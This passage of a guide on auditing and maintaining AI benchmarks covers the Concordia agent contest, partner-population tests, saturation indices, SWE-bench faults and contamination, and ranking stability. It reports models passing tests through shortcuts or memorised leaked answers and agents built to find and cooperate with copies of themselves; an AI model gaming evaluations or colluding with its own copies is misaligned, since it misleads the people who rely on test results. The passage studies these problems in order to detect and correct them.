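Ellis and colleagues also made a harder version in which an enemy may be visible only to the first agent that spots it, so agents have to pass on information through their actions. At first this made little difference to the results. The researchers believe that the list of available actions encouraged agents to favour attacking, because they could rely on an attack happening only when it was possible. When the researchers removed the list and gave the agents' side six units against the enemy's five, the gap in results between shared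 and private sight grew.

### The Concordia contest

Agents based on language models can negotiate and make promises, so they have many more ways to cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that tested this in late 2024. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote their own software around it. Their agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and took part in a reality show. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

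The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have overfitted their agents to those scenarios.

The five best agents by Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, then played with one another and the baseline. The table compares their ranks in the first round, under five ways of combining the results, with their Elo ranks in the final:

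| Agent | Approach, according to its developers | First round (of 26) | Final (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Picks a personality to suit the opponents | 1–2 | 6 |
| FluffyAgent | Works out the situation, then applies game theory | 1–5 | 2 |
| Super Agent | Models the others and avoids risk | 1–6 | 4 |
| cgcal | Looks for common ground while watching its own profit | 2–13 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | Picks the action with the smallest expected loss | 5–6 | 3 |
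| Rational agent | Baseline | 14–17 | 5 |

No single disposition clearly won. Two of the five finalists avoided risk or loss, but another entry with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th by Elo in the first round, just below the baseline. An entry called FairAltruistic came 21st. MegaMind ranked first or second by every method against the organisers' partners, but against the other finalists it ranked last by Elo and fourth by the three voting methods. Playing against the finalists therefore tested something that playing against the organisers' partners did not, though some of MegaMind's drop may be due to chance.

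These results can't rule out a shortcut, because Smith and colleagues report no scores for an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects. Always cooperating is an obvious candidate, since the organisers designed most scenarios to reward cooperation and told the teams so, though they also included some uncooperative partners. Without a score for an agent that always cooperates, a reader can't tell how much social skill an average of 0.426 represents.

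Two teams tried having their agent look for copies of itself and cooperate with them. This is possible in resident mode, where most of the other players are copies of the tested agent. The two entries came 20th and 23rd by Elo, but a stronger model might use the strategy better. If the strategy worked, a high score in resident mode would be weak evidence of how the agent treats strangers.

### Testing a new partner population

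Before admitting a new population of partners, an auditor can:

1. Choose simple strategies, including always cooperating, always defecting and copying the partner's last move. In a game without clear cooperation, doing nothing and following a fixed script can replace them.
2. Add exploiters trained on the partners already in the suite, and run them on the new partners without further training.
3. Train a new exploiter on the new partners to estimate the best possible score.
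4. Run every strategy in visitor and resident mode separately, with enough repeats to tell real differences from luck.
5. Admit the population only if at least one pair of strategies comes out in an order that no existing population produces.

The old exploiters work only in their original setting, because controls and observations differ between games. A programmer can carry the simple strategies over to a new setting, but has to rewrite each one.

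These are the scores from ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with one column for each kind of partner:

| Strategy | Always cooperates | Always defects | Flips a coin | Copies | Defects once, then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| Always defect | 40 | 10 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Copy the partner | 30 | 9 | 19.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Exploiter of the copier | 31 | 1 | 16 | 31 | 28 |
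| Best possible | 40 | 10 | 25 | 31 | 28 |

Suppose the suite already contains one partner who always cooperates and another who always defects. The strategies rank in the same order against the coin flipper as against the partner who always defects, so the auditor rejects the coin flipper. The auditor admits the copier because "always defect" drops from first place to last against it.

The partner who defects once and then copies is a harder case. It meets the rule because it is the first partner against which "always cooperate" scores higher than "copy the partner". Copying does badly because the two players end up taking turns to defect. But the exploiter trained on the ordinary copier gets 28 points, the best possible score, without any new training. It cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, so it needs to know only the time, like the nearly blind StarCraft agents.

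The maintainers can make that partner more useful by mixing it with partners who always defect and not telling the player which kind it has met. Both kinds defect in the first round. If each is equally likely, copying and the old exploiter both average 14.5 points, always cooperating averages 13.5 and always defecting averages 10. A strategy averages 18 if it cooperates for the first two rounds and then keeps cooperating until the last round only if the partner cooperated in the second. None of the simple strategies matches this score, because the player has to find out which kind of partner it has.

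## Monitoring saturation and replacing scenarios

A scenario that separates today's systems may stop doing so later. The mixed population of partners, for example, would be of little use once every new agent knew to cooperate twice and then check what its partner did. Maintainers therefore have to keep checking scenarios after admitting them and decide what to do with those that no longer separate systems.

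### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from *stagnation*. The top models' scores are too close to tell apart in both cases, but on a stagnated benchmark they are not yet near the ceiling, so the scores of better models may spread out again.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

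S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, the random error to expect from testing on only *m* items. S is 1 if the two models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7–0.9 high, 0.3–0.7 moderate, 0.01–0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

The difficulty lies in *m*. By default, the researchers use the square root of the real number of items. Suppose the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth 0.88 on 400 items:

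| Items counted | SE | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (default) | 0.095 | 0.42 | 0.84 | High |
| 400 | 0.021 | 1.89 | 0.03 | Low |

The same scores make the benchmark look nearly saturated or well short of saturation, depending on how the formula counts items. The researchers chose the square root of the item count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with full counts the largest would rarely look saturated. The square root is a practical compromise, not an estimate of how much information the items contain.

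Counting fewer items than a benchmark lists can be justified. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found that 29% of the problems in EDIT-Bench share a codebase with at least one other problem, so its 108 problems cover 86 distinct codebases. But taking the square root would reduce the count to about ten.

The effect is just as large on real benchmarks. The last column of this table applies the formula with every item counted to five examples that Akhtar and colleagues give:

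| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S, default | S, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the study stay in the same category when the researchers use the full item count. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Maintainers can therefore use the index to compare benchmarks or follow one over time, as long as they don't change the settings. They shouldn't retire a benchmark because its index has passed 0.7.

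The category names can also mislead. By the usual 95% standard, two scores differ if R is above 1.96, which means S is below about 0.02. A benchmark with an S of 0.2 has "low" saturation, yet its first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable by the index's own calculation.

An auditor who has the full score matrix can get a better answer by comparing the two models item by item. In the example with 400 items, the first model passes 368 and the fifth passes 352. Suppose their results differ on only 24 items, and the first model passes 20 of those. Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which is better, so the comparison uses only the 20 to 4 split. The gap is then about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 1.89 from the formula, which treats the two models' scores as if they came from separate tests.

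### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the default index to 60 text benchmarks. Twenty-nine scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. Benchmark age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors.

Age has a modest effect on saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. Old benchmarks may also have out-of-date leaderboards. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, so the index for such a benchmark may describe an earlier generation of models.

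The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the formula. If the benchmark in the worked example had 6,400 items instead of 400, the same two scores would give a default index of 0.49 instead of 0.84. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but a regression on this index would show less saturation on larger tests even if models' scores bunched together equally on tests of every size.

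The study found no benefit from keeping test data private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from a half to a fifth, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated ones 18% of the time. The result is a reason not to rely on privacy alone, but it is very weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, which gives some support to writing scenarios carefully.

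### Mastery or a shared shortcut

The formula doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Majumdar calculated the index by type of task and found that the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum.

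A near-perfect score is ambiguous too. Five models that can do the task and five that share a shortcut will produce the same index. To tell these cases apart, the auditor reruns the reference strategies and the positive control. Here are some possible results for a benchmark with closely bunched top models:

| Top models | Best shortcut | Positive control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 97% | The models may be using the shortcut |
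| 95% | 40% | 97% | The models may have mastered the task |
| 70% | 40% | 72% | Faults or missing information hold everyone back |
| 70% | 40% | 98% | The models still lack something |

The auditor should also compare which scenarios the shortcut and each model fail, because a model can get a similar total without using the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut fails seven of 100 scenarios and a top model fails five. If their failures were unrelated, they would have fewer than one failed scenario in common on average. If they have four in common, either the model is behaving like the shortcut or those four scenarios are unusually hard.

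To tell whether a model relies on the shortcut or has the intended ability, the writer can make new paired scenarios that the shortcut fails and the positive control passes easily. A model that relies on the shortcut will do much worse on the new pairs, while one with the intended ability should keep most of its score. New scenarios also help when nobody has listed the shortcut, or when the models have memorised the old answers.

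### How long recent benchmarks lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took about 14 months to saturate. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

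The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. The first score was on 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revised set of 43, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The old answer key may therefore have marked some correct early answers as wrong, so the real improvement was probably somewhat smaller than the two scores suggest.

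#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure after its release in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

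OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a specific function name, and others checked for features the description didn't include.

That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass them, they would cap honest scores at about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

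OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the task. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its hints to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

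#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which an automated process judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), four and a half months after making it.

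If about 30% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80.3% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, so a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it. Maintainers therefore can't correct the total just by adding points.

A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), looked for tests that are too strict. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and the researchers flagged a task only if both models predicted that some reasonable solution would fail. This method caught 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had already identified as too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks known to be sound. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

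Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, then rescored 2,186 failed solutions, and 61% passed. This would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 best entries, or up to 12 percentage points. The true correction is probably smaller, because some of the extra passes may be wrong solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed there too.

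Other groups have repaired SWE-bench Pro instead of abandoning it. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose developers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them.

### Add, replace, reweight, hide or retire

Maintainers have five main choices when scenarios stop working:

| Choice | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add scenarios | The old ones work but miss an important distinction | Older systems need new runs |
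| Replace scenarios | A scenario is broken, leaked or open to a shortcut | Old and new totals are not comparable |
| Change the weights | Near-duplicates or very easy scenarios dominate the average | The ranking depends on a judgement |
| Keep scenarios hidden | Developers could train on the answers | Outsiders can't check for faults |
| Retire the suite | Capable systems have mastered it, or it has too many faults to repair | Weaker systems may still need it |

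A scenario that every top model passes may still separate weaker systems, and it can reveal when a new model has lost an old ability. Maintainers can give it less weight and run it less often, but they should immediately remove a scenario with a broken scorer, since its results can mislead at any level of ability.

Retiring a benchmark too completely makes it harder to compare models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* shows this problem for India. The Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but several leading developers no longer report scores on these tests, so readers can't compare their models with the Indian ones. The paper also warns that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove saturation. Running the current frontier models one last time before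 retiring a benchmark would leave a fixed point for later comparisons.

Hidden scenarios work best alongside public ones of the same kind. Outsiders can find faults in the public ones, and a model that does much better on the public scenarios than on equally difficult hidden ones has probably trained on the public ones. Hidden scenarios that differ from the public ones, as in ARC-AGI-3, give better protection but don't allow this comparison.

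### Linking old and new versions

When maintainers replace some scenarios, the new average is not comparable with the old one. The simplest solution is to run the same models on both versions. If an old model is no longer available, maintainers can use the scenarios that appear in both versions as a *link*, as school examiners do when they compare results from different years.

Suppose each version has 100 scenarios, 40 of them shared. Model X took only the old version and Model Y only the new one:

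| Model | Shared scenarios passed | Others passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (old version) | 28 of 40 | 52 of 60 | 80% |
| Y (new version) | 34 of 40 | 26 of 60 | 60% |

X has the higher total, but Y did better on the scenarios that both took. The new version is evidently harder.

The auditor can estimate X's score on the new version by comparing odds (passes divided by failures). On the shared scenarios, Y's odds are 34/6, or 5.67, which is 2.43 times X's odds of 28/12, or 2.33. On the 60 new scenarios, Y's odds are 26/34, or 0.76. Dividing by 2.43 gives X estimated odds of 0.31, which is a pass rate of 24%, or about 14 scenarios. Adding the 28 shared scenarios that X passed gives an estimated total of 42 out of 100, or 42%.

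This calculation treats the scenarios within each group as equally hard and assumes that the ratio between the two models' odds is the same in both groups. *Item response theory*, the statistical method that testing organisations use, does not need the first assumption because it estimates a separate difficulty for each scenario. But no method makes up for having too few shared scenarios. With 40 shared scenarios, random error in the link alone gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 57% for X's total.

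The shared scenarios must keep the same text, scorer and harness. They should also match the whole suite's mix of abilities and cover a range of difficulty, because scenarios that every model passes don't help compare models. Leaks are the greatest danger, since the shared scenarios are the oldest. If six of Y's 34 passes came from leaked answers, the two models' true scores on the shared scenarios would be equal, and X's estimated total would be 54% instead of 42%. Keeping the shared scenarios hidden from the start reduces this risk.

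After each new version, the auditor can check the link by comparing how much the difficulty of each shared scenario has changed. If one has become much easier while the rest have hardly changed, it has probably leaked, and the auditor should leave it out of the calculation.

### More diverse suites and less stable rankings

An audit favours scenarios that rank strategies in a new order. This makes a suite more informative but less stable, a trade-off that Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates.

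Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models, and adding a weak model can then change the order of the strong ones. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank Models A, B and C, and then Model D joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie, with ten wins each over other models. After D joins, B has 19 wins and A has 16, even though A still beats B on six of the nine tasks.

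This is a case of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting. It implies that no method of combining task rankings can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible set of tasks. The overall ranking should put model A above model B if every task does, no single task should determine the overall ranking, and the order of A and B should depend only on how the tasks rank those two. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for patterns in the rankings that avoid the problem. In one such pattern, the models fit on a single line, and each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it.

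#### Measuring the trade-off

Zhang and Hardt measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree. If there are *n* tasks and *k* models, and Tᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the tasks, then

diversity = 1 − 12Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² / (n²(k³ − k))

where T̄ is the average of the sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models the same way. If two tasks rank three models in opposite orders, all the sums are equal and diversity is 1.

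For benchmarks that average scores, they measure stability by replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This pulls models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order, so it works like reducing the task's weight. They then search for the combination of these replacements that changes the final ranking most.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that switch order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
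|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (an early version) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 when instability was measured by pairs of models that switch order, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move in the ranking. For benchmarks that count wins, where the rankings were disturbed by adding weaker models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50, respectively.

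Part of this trade-off follows from logic. No set of positive weights can put B above A if every task ranks A higher, but some weights usually can when the tasks disagree. None of the benchmarks tested in the experiments deviated much from the trade-off.

The size of the effect is less certain. The plots for averaged scores contain only ten points, three of which the researchers constructed for comparison. The researchers also looked for the worst case, and their main test could reduce a task's weight to about 1% of its original value, which no maintainer would do by accident. Even when they kept at least half of each task's answers intact, though, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move about 45 places out of 100.

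High diversity can also come from noise, and a benchmark with completely random scores would be the most diverse by this measure. The researchers used only the top 100 models on that leaderboard, and models that are nearly tied will change places from task to task by chance.

#### What this means for adding scenarios

Adding a useful scenario can make a ranking less stable, as in the refusal suite. The keyword filter dominates "always comply" on S1 to S4, so no choice of weights can put "always comply" ahead. Once the maintainers add Candidate B, the question about killing a Python process, "always comply" will lead if B has more weight than S1 and S2 combined.

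The maintainers should still admit Candidate B. The ranking was stable earlier because the benchmark did not test something the filter does badly. The careful reader passes every scenario, so it stays in first place whatever the weights. Only strategies with different strengths can change places, and a single ranking of these hides information that readers need. Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests would be more useful.

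Maintainers should choose the weights before seeing the new results and report how much each model's rank changes under other reasonable weights. *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calculates both diversity and sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

Close rankings are also easier to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training for specific tasks as vote-buying, with a fixed cost for each task. On a suite of 50 equally weighted scenarios, a developer whose model is one point behind the leader needs to train it to pass only one more scenario. A change in first place is therefore weak evidence of progress when the top scores are close.

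### A schedule of checks

SWE-bench Pro's rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months suggests that an annual review is too slow for a suite that developers are actively trying to beat. This schedule combines checks for each new top model with a review every three months:

| When | Check | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model enters the top five | Read a sample of its passing runs | Some passes break the rules | Repair the scorer and rescore |
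| A model enters the top five | Compare the first and fifth models item by item | The gap is under two standard errors | Rerun the reference strategies and the positive control |
| Every three months | Improve the cheap shortcuts and run them again | A shortcut's score exceeds its cap | Replace the scenarios it passes, or pair them with new ones |
| Every three months | Review the scenarios that most top models fail | The positive control fails, or the scorer rejects a valid solution | Repair or remove them |
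| Every three months | Ask models for details that the task doesn't reveal | A model supplies them | Replace the scenario and keep the new one hidden |
| Before a new version | Recalculate the ranking with other reasonable weights | First place changes | Publish separate scores for each ability |
| After a new version | Compare the difficulty of the shared scenarios | One has become much easier than the rest | Leave it out of the link |
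| The top models match the positive control | Run them on newly written scenarios | They match it there too, while the shortcuts fail | Retire the suite or reduce it to an occasional check |

If several signs appear at once, the maintainers should repair the scorer first, because every other check relies on its results. They should then deal with broken and leaked scenarios, recalculate the scores and check whether the top models still have similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Aggarwal and Hu found 33 to 60 extra passes per entry, so repairing the tests could separate the top entries again or change their order.
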